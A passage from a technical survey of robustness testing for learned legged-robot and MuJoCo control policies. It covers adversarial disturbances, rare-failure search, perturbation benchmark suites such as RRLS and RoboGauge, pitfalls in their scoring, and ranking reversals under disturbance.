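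For the fast-moving hip joint, the filter removes about 0.055 radians of typical noise but adds a lag error of up to 0.25 radians. For a torso that tilts at only 0.3 rad/s, the lag error is 0.012 radians, so the filter is worthwhile. Faster sensors reduce the lag, since averaging five readings at 1,000 Hz adds only 2 milliseconds of delay. Other filters avoid much of the lag by using a model of the body to predict its movement, but their predictions get worse when the robot's mass or the floor differs from the model.

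## How much worse is a disturbance chosen to do harm?

In most of the tests so far, the pushes, noise and delays were random or fixed in advance. An adversary, meaning a second learner or search procedure that picks disturbances to lower the policy's return, can do far more damage within the same limits. On the simulated Humanoid, random errors in the sensor readings didn't lower a standard policy's return, but errors of the same maximum size chosen to do harm cut it by 83%.

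### What random trials miss

Suppose one disturbance in 1,000 makes a robot fall. The probability that 100 independent random trials all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

so a tester has a 90% chance of seeing no fall. Even 1,000 trials miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall takes about 3,000 trials, or in general about $3/p$. Conversely, 100 trials without a fall rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

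A harmful disturbance can easily be this rare if it consists of several steps. For example, a walker might fall only when ten successive sideways forces all point left. If each force independently has an equal chance of pointing left or right, this happens in one of every $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of ten on average, whereas an adversary that has found the pattern can produce it every time.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found even rarer failures. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand, using just under 300,000 episodes. The median trained policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test would need more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

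Their search drew on earlier versions of the policy, which had fallen more often. A network trained on those falls predicted how dangerous each starting pose was. The search then drew many ordinary starting poses and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the humanoid fell. The median search needed 33 episodes and took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

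The same network can help estimate how often falls occur in normal use. The tester simulates dangerous poses more often than they would naturally occur, then corrects for this:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,C_i.$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the robot falls from pose $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the probability density of that pose under normal conditions, and $g$ is its density in the test. If the test picks a pose 50 times as often as it normally occurs, a fall from it counts as one-fiftieth of a fall. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with this method, and 510,000 with random testing, to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

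### How to attack a frozen policy

A starting pose is a single choice, but an adversary can also intervene at every step. The usual procedure is:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Limit the disturbance, for example to a maximum force or sensor error.
3. Train an adversary that chooses a disturbance at each step and earns reward when the policy does badly.
4. Run the frozen policy against the finished adversary in new episodes, and report its return or fall rate.

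Because the policy no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the simulator. Finding a harmful disturbance is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the adversary doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

The simplest reward for the adversary is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this on a four-legged robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, but it didn't produce falls. A fall ended the episode and the robot's penalties, so the adversary gained more by making the robot walk badly. The researchers produced falls by penalizing the adversary for every step the robot survived and rewarding it for tilt, shaking and excessive motor torque.

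The return under attack is only an upper bound on the true worst case. If $\nu_{\text{found}}$ is the adversary that the search produced, then

$$J(\pi, \nu_{\text{found}}) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu),$$

where the minimum covers all adversaries within the limits. A fall proves that the policy can fail. If the search finds no fall, the policy may be safe, or the search may be too weak.

### Small errors in the sensor readings

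Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a formal basis for sensor errors. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\hat s$ from an allowed set:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every reading } i\}.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ applies to normalized readings, so 0.075 means roughly 7.5% of a reading's usual spread. The worst-case expected return from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$, satisfies

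$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s),\; s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

The policy chooses its command from the false reading, but the body moves from its true state.

The paper also proves that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest change that a false reading can cause in the policy's distribution of commands. On its own, this guarantee is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if a false reading changes the distribution by less than about 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap.

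The result still suggests what to train for: similar readings should lead to similar commands. The paper's defence, SA-PPO, adds a penalty to the standard PPO algorithm:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_j \frac{\left(\mu_j(\hat s) - \mu_j(s)\right)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average command to motor $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the spread of the random variation added to it in training. The table shows mean returns over 50 episodes. The last column gives the lowest return under five attacks, four of them designed to do harm.

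| Task | Training | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors reduced the PPO policies' return by at most 8%, but the strongest attack reduced it by 77 to 83%. A return of 884 on Humanoid corresponds to a fall after roughly 170 steps, or 2.5 seconds. SA-PPO kept 92% of its return on Humanoid but only 40% on Hopper.

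Simply training the policy on attacked readings made it perform worse. A hopper trained with attacks in half its steps scored 174 even without an attack.

### Learned adversaries and ATLA

The attacks in the table follow fixed recipes for choosing a false reading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced these recipes with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. Its defence, called ATLA, alternates between updating the adversary and updating the policy, keeping the other fixed each time. The strongest version also has a memory of past readings and a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO.

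*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, published later in 2021, attacked the same policies with the same limits. Its adversary learns to choose a direction in which to push the policy's commands, and the attack then calculates the false reading that pushes them furthest that way. For Ant, the adversary has to learn to choose 8 numbers instead of 111. Unlike the ATLA adversary, this attack needs access to the policy's internal workings.

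| Task | Training | No attack | Strongest attack in the ATLA paper | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

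The PPO policies have negative returns on HalfCheetah and Ant because the attacks made these robots run backwards. ATLA helped on every task, but it lowered the normal return by 6 to 14% on all but Hopper.

On Ant, ATLA needed all its parts to do well under attack. Under the strongest attack in the ATLA paper, alternating training alone gave a return of 33, and adding memory raised it to 716. SA-PPO, which has only the smoothness penalty, reached 2,511, and combining all three parts gave 3,765.

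Hundreds of adversaries had failed to push the return below that last figure, yet the later attack cut it to 220. The HalfCheetah results show that a newer attack isn't always stronger, so it is safer to try several and report the lowest return. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also trained an Ant policy against its own adversary. That policy kept a return of 2,986 under the same kind of attack, but this is also only an upper bound on its worst-case return.

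*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier versions of alternating training took twice as many training steps and worked only with algorithms that learn from fresh data after each update.

### Errors chosen by a language model

An adversary can do harm without training against the policy. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues gave a language model a description of the Ant task, the robot's current state and its reward, and asked it for a false state to pass to a PPO policy. With errors limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, the language model's false states lowered the return more than random errors drawn uniformly from the same range. Attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500 steps.

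The comparison suggests that general knowledge of a task is enough to choose errors that are worse than random. But the random errors were unusually harmful, because a number between 0.2 and 0.8 is always positive and averages 0.5. This gives the errors a steady bias, which a policy can't average out over time. The experiment also doesn't compare the language model with a trained adversary, which can learn from thousands of failures of the policy it attacks.

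### Pushes, commands and tilt errors on legged robots

Shi and colleagues tested whether small disturbances could also bring down controllers for ANYmal. They began with a simple simulated policy that walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s and couldn't see the terrain. Four standard tests pushed the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis:

- a constant force in a random direction;
- a random force every two seconds;
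- the maximum force in a random direction every two seconds;
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

Part of this difference may come from timing, because the adversary could change the force at every control step. But another policy, trained with random forces of up to 100 N that changed more often (five times a second), still fell when an adversary applied forces within the same limit. It did withstand larger forces than a policy trained without random forces.

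People found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy with a joystick. The volunteers could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to similar information and five decisions a second toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds.

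The harder target was a policy that had controlled ANYmal in an underground robotics competition and rarely failed in the field. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forward and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in measured roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on each foot | ±15 N |

The first two rows count as one kind. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 20 milliseconds. A smoothness penalty also discouraged the adversary from jumping between extremes, which an unrestricted adversary tends to do.

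No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two kinds did. As with mass and friction, testing one kind at a time would have missed these failures. On stairs, the adversary used commands to turn the robot towards the edge before tipping it over.

The attack also worked on the real robot on flat ground, using only commands and orientation errors. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but kept walking with errors of up to 2 degrees. An early stop protected the hardware in the 3-degree test.

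Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition policy, with the adversary active in 5% of cases. New adversaries could no longer topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its speed tracking barely changed. However, retraining may fix only the weakness that the adversary found. After the simple policy had trained against pushes to one side, a new adversary toppled it with pushes to the other.

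Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have such weaknesses. A similar attack, using commands and orientation errors, toppled a simulated Unitree A1 whose controller plans its movements from a physics model.

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap on a simulated Unitree G1. Policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under an adversary with the same limits. The adversary could alter sensor readings, motor commands, joint stiffness and torque. Training penalized it for each step on which it intervened, so it learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and intervene when the robot was about to climb stairs.

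The success rate under attack rose to 95.7% after further training against such an adversary. A new kind of adversary might still find a weakness, as happened with ATLA.

Few other studies have tested legged robots this way. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), which searches for difficult terrain instead of harmful pushes, found only a few studies that deliberately generate failures.

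### Could such disturbances happen by chance?

A fall caused by an adversary may be weak evidence of how a robot would perform in ordinary use, because wind and sensor noise aren't chosen to make it fall. This objection is strongest for the MuJoCo attacks on sensor readings, where the adversary can alter every reading independently, reverse the error from one step to the next, and report a joint velocity that contradicts the reported joint angles. The resulting returns measure how sensitive a policy is to errors, not how often it would fall in ordinary use.

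The objection doesn't apply to the search by Uesato and colleagues. They took every starting pose from the usual distribution, so random testing would eventually have found the same falls.

The ANYmal attack lies between these cases. Motion capture showed that the robot's orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times, even on flat indoor ground. The adversary's errors were therefore realistic in size, but natural errors will rarely occur in the sequence it chose.

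Natural disturbances also tend to occur together. Orientation errors grow on slippery or uneven ground and after a push, when a robot is already struggling to balance. A random test that draws each disturbance independently produces these combinations less often than they occur naturally, and on ANYmal two kinds of disturbance at once were enough to cause a fall.

Rare sequences also matter more for a robot that works all day. A controller that issues 50 commands a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If a harmful sequence began at one step in a million, the robot would fall about every five and a half hours. The ANYmal study didn't measure this rate. Measuring it would require a realistic model of how natural errors develop over time, which the weighting method of Uesato and colleagues could use.

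Some disturbances may be deliberate. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that an attacker could read a robot's stride from video and time an attack for when the robot is least stable.

Weaknesses that an adversary exploits can also matter on ordinary ground. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared their adversarially trained policy with the randomly trained one on a real G1 with no adversary present, running 20 trials on each surface. Successes rose from 9 to 17 on stairs, from 11 to 18 on slopes and from 16 to 19 on grass. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the adversarial training started from a policy that could already walk.

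## What do the standard perturbation suites test?

Researchers often design a stress test together with the method it evaluates, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. A perturbation suite is a shared set of tasks, disturbances and scoring rules. The four suites described below mostly test changes in mass and friction, and random noise. Only one scores robots on rough terrain, and none has a standard score for delay.

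### A grid of changed bodies and floors

RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor, and a cart that balances a pole. For most tasks, Zouitine and colleagues define three uncertainty sets, which vary one, two or three physical properties. The table gives the ranges for the four running tasks, with default values in brackets and masses in kilograms.

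| Task | First property | Second property | Third property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | left front leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | right front leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.0) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| Walker2d | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

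When friction is the only property varied on HalfCheetah, its range stops at 3.0.

The tester runs a frozen policy on an evenly spaced grid of these values and holds the properties constant during each episode. With $m$ values for each of $d$ properties, the grid contains $m^d$ environments.

| Values per property | One property | Two properties | Three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
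| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 (default) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

The default of ten values comes from the code repository of SuReLI, the team that created the suite. Zouitine and colleagues tested each of ten trained policies for five episodes in every environment. On a grid of 1,000 environments, that is 50,000 episodes per method and task, or up to 50 million simulated steps, the same number used to train the ten policies.

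The suite then rescales the worst-case or average-case return $v$ of each method:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}.$$

TD3 trains only in the default environment and scores 0. M2TD3, a version of TD3 that trains against the property values it estimates to be worst, scores 1 if it beats TD3. On Hopper, the worst-case returns were 69 for TD3, 274 for M2TD3 and 245 for domain randomization. Domain randomization therefore scores (245 − 69) / (274 − 69) = 0.86.

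RRLS also includes force sets taken from earlier work on adversarial training. These let an adversary push selected body parts with a force between −3 and 3 in each of two directions. The adversary can push the torso and both front legs on Ant, which gives it six forces to control, and only the foot on Hopper, which gives it two.

The same limit is much harsher for some bodies than for others. If the forces are in newtons, three 3 N forces in the same direction add up to the weight of the 911-gram Ant. On Hopper, 3 N is about 4% of the weight of the torso and thigh alone.

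### A kit for building disturbances

Robust-Gymnasium leaves most of the test design to its users, who choose a task, one or more disruptors, and a schedule. A disruptor can alter the robot's readings, its commands, its environment, or the reward. Changing the reward affects what a policy learns but makes no difference to a frozen policy, which no longer uses the reward.

Gu and colleagues provide four modes of disturbance:

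- **Random disturbance** adds noise from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. It works with every disruptor.
- **Adversarial disturbance** lets another algorithm choose the change within set limits. It also works with every disruptor.
- **Internal dynamic shift** changes the robot's own body, for example by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
- **External disturbance** changes the surroundings, for example with wind, different friction or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

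A disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode, or at fixed or random intervals. Users can apply it throughout training or only during testing.

The 2025 Robust-Gymnasium paper describes more than sixty tasks in eleven groups, and the current documentation lists at least 170. Many of them don't involve walking. In the 2025 version, at least 25 tasks were for robot arms and hands, and another 32 came from three groups built on the standard MuJoCo bodies: ordinary tasks, tasks with safety limits, and tasks in which several policies share control of one body. Not every task supports every disturbance, so there are fewer different tests of walking than the number of tasks suggests.

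The suite has no overall score. Gu and colleagues mostly report return. For the algorithms designed for robustness, they applied disturbances during both training and testing, so those results don't measure how a finished policy copes with disturbances it hasn't encountered.

### Learned and engineered controllers on the same tasks

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite of three systems, none of them a legged robot: a cart-pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold a position or follow a path.

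These systems are simple enough for the suite to supply their equations of motion, so engineers can test controllers calculated from a model alongside learned policies. The suite can vary starting states, masses and lengths, and apply outside forces. It can also disturb readings and commands with random noise, a step (a sudden change that lasts) or an impulse (a brief change).

The main measure is a cost that grows with the square of each error:

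$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}) + (u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})^\top R\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the state, $u_i$ the command, and the superscript "ref" marks their target values. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each error counts. Testers can also define limits, such as a maximum pole angle, and measure how often a controller exceeds them.

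When Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole, two controllers that used a model of the pole's motion seemed to lose less performance than the learned policies that had no model. The model-based controllers had no such advantage when commands were noisy. A policy trained to withstand harmful changes to its commands performed well with noisy commands but less well when the pole's length changed. Good performance under one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence of good performance under another.

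### Rough terrain in a second simulator

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* introduced RoboGauge in 2026. It is the only one of the four suites designed specifically for legged robots. It tests policies in the MuJoCo simulator after they have been trained to control a Unitree Go2 in a different simulator, IsaacGym. A policy that relies on quirks of IsaacGym should do worse in MuJoCo.

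The seven terrain configurations are flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in both directions. All except flat ground have ten levels of difficulty. Stair height increases by 3 cm per level up to level 4 and by 1 cm per level after that, reaching 23 cm at level 10.

For each combination of terrain and friction, the program works as follows:

1. It runs the policy five times at one level. The robot has to reach a target position.
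2. If the robot succeeds often enough, the program tries a harder level, and otherwise an easier one, until it finds the highest level $L$ that the policy can pass.
3. It measures the quality of movement $Q$ at that level, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It calculates the score $S = 0.09\,(L-1) + 0.19\,Q$.

Quality is the weighted geometric mean of eight measures: errors in linear and turning speed, motor power, joint limits, sideways tilt, smoothness of torque, and margins against tipping and slipping. The mean is zero if any measure is zero, so a robot that does very badly on one can't fully make up for it on the others.

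Under this formula, good movement can outweigh one level of difficulty. A policy that passes level 6 with a quality of 0.9 scores 0.621, while one that passes level 7 with a quality of 0.4 scores 0.616. The maximum score is 1, for passing level 10 with perfect quality. The final score is the average over seven terrains and nine friction values.

Five runs give little evidence of whether a policy passes a level. The pass mark is 80% or more in the paper's diagram but more than 80% in its text, so a policy needs at least four successes under the first rule and all five under the second. A policy whose true success rate is 80% would pass 74% of the time under the first rule and 33% under the second.

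The researchers checked the suite against a real Go2, using a policy that had done well in training but poorly on the robot. MuJoCo's predictions were closer to the real measurements than IsaacGym's on five of the six measures. The exception was linear speed tracking, where MuJoCo's average error was 0.087 and IsaacGym's was 0.022.

The suite also ranked four policies in the same order as sideways pull tests on the real robot. The policies scored 0.67, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51 in the suite, and stayed up in 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 pulls. On smooth tiled stairs, the second and third policies swapped places. Four policies are too few to establish how well the score predicts real performance, but this is more direct evidence than the other three suites offer for legged robots.

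### The four suites compared

| Suite | Tasks | Disturbances | Protocol | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | six MuJoCo tasks, four of them running | masses, friction, forces from an adversary | grid with ten values per property by default | worst-case or average-case return, scaled by TD3 and M2TD3 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | more than 60 in 2025, including walking, arms and hands | readings, rewards, commands, body, surroundings | the user chooses the disturbance and its timing | no overall score, usually return |
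| safe-control-gym | cart-pole and two simplified drones | noise, steps, impulses, forces, masses, lengths | the user chooses the disturbance and its size | tracking cost or error, broken limits |
| RoboGauge | one four-legged robot on seven terrains | different simulator, terrain difficulty, friction | search for the hardest level passed | 0 to 1, from level and quality of movement |

Computer animation also has a robustness benchmark for character locomotion controllers, published in 2026 in *Computer Animation and Virtual Worlds*. In earlier animation research, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2015) pushed human volunteers and a simulated biped for *Push-Recovery Stability of Biped Locomotion*. Walking speed and the timing of the push affected stability, and a crouched gait withstood sideways pushes significantly better than a normal one. This dependence on gait and timing is a problem for robot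 tests too.

They suggest that a fair comparison should adjust for such differences in gait. RRLS doesn't adjust for them, because each policy runs at whatever speed it learned. A slow, crouched walker could therefore do better under disturbance without being better at recovering its balance. RoboGauge commands a speed and penalizes deviations from it, which partly addresses the problem.

### Arbitrary ranges and unlikely bodies

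The grid determines what an average score measures. If Walker2d's ten friction values include both ends of the range, the first three are 0.1, 0.53 and 0.97. Only two of the ten are below the default of 0.7, so average-case return mostly reflects performance on floors with more grip than the default. Spacing them by a constant ratio would put five below the default.

The wide gap between the grid's two lowest friction values, 0.1 and 0.53, also means the tests can miss differences between gaits. By the slip rule from the friction tests, a leg that pushes off at 10 degrees from vertical slips when friction is below 0.18, and one that pushes off at 25 degrees slips below 0.47. Both would slip at 0.1 and hold at 0.53, so their results would look the same even though they start to slip at different friction levels.

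On Ant, the grid mostly contains bodies that no real robot would have. With the same spacing, at least one front leg has more than five times its normal mass in 990 of the 1,000 environments. In the most extreme case, a 3 kg leg is attached to a 0.1 kg torso. A payload can make a real robot's torso much heavier, but nothing in ordinary use makes one leg 75 times as heavy as normal.

Policies trained with domain randomization had an average return of 7,501 across the Ant grid, so many of these unusual bodies can run. But an average over them is weak evidence of how well a policy would control a robot whose leg masses vary by a few percent.

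Hopper's default torso mass of 3.53 kg is outside the test range of 0.1 to 3.0 kg. A TD3 policy trained on the default body is therefore tested only with lighter torsos, although heavier loads are a more common concern with real robots. Neither the two-property nor the three-property grid includes the environment in which that policy trained.

Domain randomization and M2TD3 train on the same range that the test uses, so they have to interpolate, while TD3 has to extrapolate. This is a reasonable test of whether a method can use a known range, but it doesn't show how domain randomization or M2TD3 performs under conditions it wasn't trained on.

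Ranges based on measurements would be easier to interpret. An engineer could weigh the payloads a robot is expected to carry, measure friction on the floors where it will work, and record which values occur together. Extreme tests could then have a score separate from the average over likely conditions.

### Scores that can mislead

RRLS takes its property ranges from the work that introduced M2TD3 and uses M2TD3's performance to define a score of 1. It therefore compares other methods with M2TD3 on ranges that M2TD3's own designers used.

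The scale also changes when the reference algorithm does. If better settings raised M2TD3's worst-case return on Hopper from 274 to 479, domain randomization's score would drop from 0.86 to 0.43, even though its policies had not changed.

A normalized score of 1 isn't necessarily a good result, either. On Hopper it corresponds to a worst-case return of 274. A hopper that moves forward earns about one point or more per step, so one with a return of 274 must have fallen within about 2.2 seconds. Readers can detect this failure from the raw returns, which Zouitine and colleagues publish alongside the normalized scores.

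On the standing-up task, one point on the normalized scale is the difference in worst-case return between TD3 and M2TD3, about 7,300. The standard deviation between training runs is larger, about 16,600 for TD3 and 24,300 for M2TD3, so a one-point difference could easily be luck.

Averaging results over time can also favor controllers that fail early. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) scored cart-pole controllers by their average result per time step. Under large step disturbances to the commands, SAC failed quickly but scored slightly higher than the other algorithms, which Glossop attributes to SAC's shorter episodes.

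In a made-up example, one controller keeps the pole up for all 250 steps but stays far from the target position, at an average cost of 2 per step. Another drops the pole after 20 steps, at an average cost of 1.5. The second scores better because the average leaves out the 230 steps it missed. Assigning a high cost to every missed step would correct this, as would reporting survival separately.

RoboGauge averages scores across terrains, so a policy can fail on one type of terrain and still score well. A policy that scores 0.8 on six terrains and 0 on the seventh has a final score of 0.69, which is higher than the 0.67 of the best policy in the paper. That robot might be unable to go down stairs, so a buyer whose building has stairs would need the separate terrain scores.

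### Few tests of delay or new terrain

The lack of delay tests is a serious gap, because even short delays sharply reduced scores on Hopper. RRLS and safe-control-gym list no delay setting among their disturbances. Gu and colleagues mention time delays as one reason a robot's readings can be wrong, but delay isn't one of their four modes. The suite that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used in 2020 did include delays, so such tests are feasible.

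RoboGauge can simulate motor delay, noisy readings and extra payload, but its final score doesn't appear to test any of them separately. The score uses nine conditions, and the settings in the paper's appendix list exactly nine friction values, from 0.2 to 1.0.

Despite its range of levels, its terrain is also little or no harder than what the paper's own policy trained on. That policy trained on stairs of 5 to 25.7 cm, and the test stairs are 8 to 23 cm high. The steepest test slope is 29.7 degrees, compared with 29.6 degrees in training, and the highest obstacle is 28 cm, compared with 27.5 cm. The test goes most clearly beyond training in friction, where three of the nine values are below the training range of 0.5 to 1.5.

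### Tuning to the suite

A fixed suite can lose its value as researchers optimize for it. RoboGauge's designers trained each algorithm with three random seeds and kept the policy with the highest RoboGauge score. They also used the suite to refine their training method, and the changes raised its peak score by 11%. The final score therefore partly measures how well they tuned to the test. Their trials on the real robot are a more independent check.

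Robust-Gymnasium lets researchers choose which disturbances to test, so they can report only the favorable results. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods under 20 independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Reporting only that disturbance would make one method look better.

Gu and colleagues built their suite partly because researchers often evaluate robust methods in narrow, one-off environments that can favour the proposed algorithm. Shared software makes tests easier to reproduce, but researchers can still choose ones that favour their method. A stronger protocol would set the disturbances before training and hide some of them until researchers had chosen their final policy. The hidden disturbances would need to include new kinds as well as new values of familiar ones.

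## Do the best scorers stay best under disturbance?

In several comparisons, the method that scored best under normal conditions also scored best under disturbance, but the order of the other methods changed much more easily. Many of these changes were between methods whose scores were already too close to tell apart under normal conditions.

Researchers use score rankings to choose algorithms, so it matters whether those rankings hold under disturbance. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained three standard algorithms on 13 movements of a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, with five seeds per movement. PPO reached an average training return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080, which is one reason the software uses PPO by default. The comparison covers only training conditions, so it does not show whether PPO would also be the best choice for a robot that gets pushed or carries a load.

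### What counts as a ranking reversal

Policies $A$ and $B$ reverse their ranking under a test condition $\xi$ if

$$J(A; P_0) > J(B; P_0) \quad\text{and}\quad J(A; \xi) < J(B; \xi).$$

A controller can lose less return than another under disturbance and still rank below it. For example, if controller $A$'s return drops from 4,000 to 3,000 and controller $B$'s from 2,800 to 2,700, $B$ is less sensitive to the disturbance but $A$ still scores higher. The order can also reverse between two disturbed conditions, as it did for two of the stiffness settings when the pushes on a four-legged robot got stronger.

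For a whole list of methods, Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. If $C$ pairs of methods have the same order in both conditions and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then for $n$ methods

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Five methods form ten pairs, and each pair that the two rankings order differently lowers tau by 0.2. With so few methods, even a fairly high tau is weak evidence of agreement, because a random second ranking would give 0.6 or higher in 12% of cases.

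Tau gives a swap over one point of return the same weight as a swap over a thousand. A comparison of learning methods therefore also has to consider how much results vary between training runs. If each method has $n$ runs, with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the gap between their means is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}.$$

With ten runs per method, a gap of more than about 2.2 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. We call such a gap "clear" below.

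| Nominal gap | Gap under disturbance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| clear, A ahead | clear, B ahead | reversal |
| unclear | clear | disturbance breaks a tie |
| clear | unclear | the leader loses its lead |
| clear, A ahead | clear, A ahead | the order holds |

A tester who has the score of every run can check a reversal directly by resampling:

1. Draw ten of A's runs at random with replacement, so that some runs may occur twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
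2. Calculate each method's mean in both conditions, keeping the two scores of each run together.
3. Record whether the order reverses.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often the reversal occurs.

### Average and worst case in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues compared TD3, M2TD3, domain randomization, RARL and NR-MDP on the RRLS grids that vary three physical properties. RARL trains the policy against an adversary that disturbs the robot's physics, while NR-MDP uses an adversary that mixes its own motor commands with the policy's. The table gives the results on Walker2d, with the standard deviation across ten training runs.

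| Method | Average-case return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 4,611 ± 463 | 1,318 ± 778 |
| M2TD3 | 4,311 ± 878 | 2,214 ± 1,330 |
| TD3 | 2,965 ± 685 | 114 ± 211 |
| RARL | 2,493 ± 1,114 | 360 ± 186 |
| NR-MDP | 1,501 ± 454 | 16 ± 4 |

Domain randomization has the best average and M2TD3 the best worst case. TD3 and RARL also swap places. The other eight pairs keep their order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same calculation for all five tasks gives:

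| Task | Swapped pairs | Tau | Swaps with both gaps clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | domain randomization and M2TD3; domain randomization and RARL; TD3 and NR-MDP | 0.4 | the first two |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 and RARL; NR-MDP and RARL | 0.6 | both |
| Hopper | domain randomization and M2TD3; TD3 and RARL; NR-MDP and RARL | 0.4 | the last two |
| Standing up | domain randomization and M2TD3; domain randomization and RARL | 0.6 | none |
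| Walker2d | domain randomization and M2TD3; TD3 and RARL | 0.6 | none |

Twelve of the 50 pairs swap order under disturbance, but only six of these are clear reversals. Four of the six matter little in practice, because both methods fail in the worst case. On Hopper, RARL's worst-case return is 170 and TD3's is 69, so both typically fall within a second and a half. On HalfCheetah, both returns are negative.

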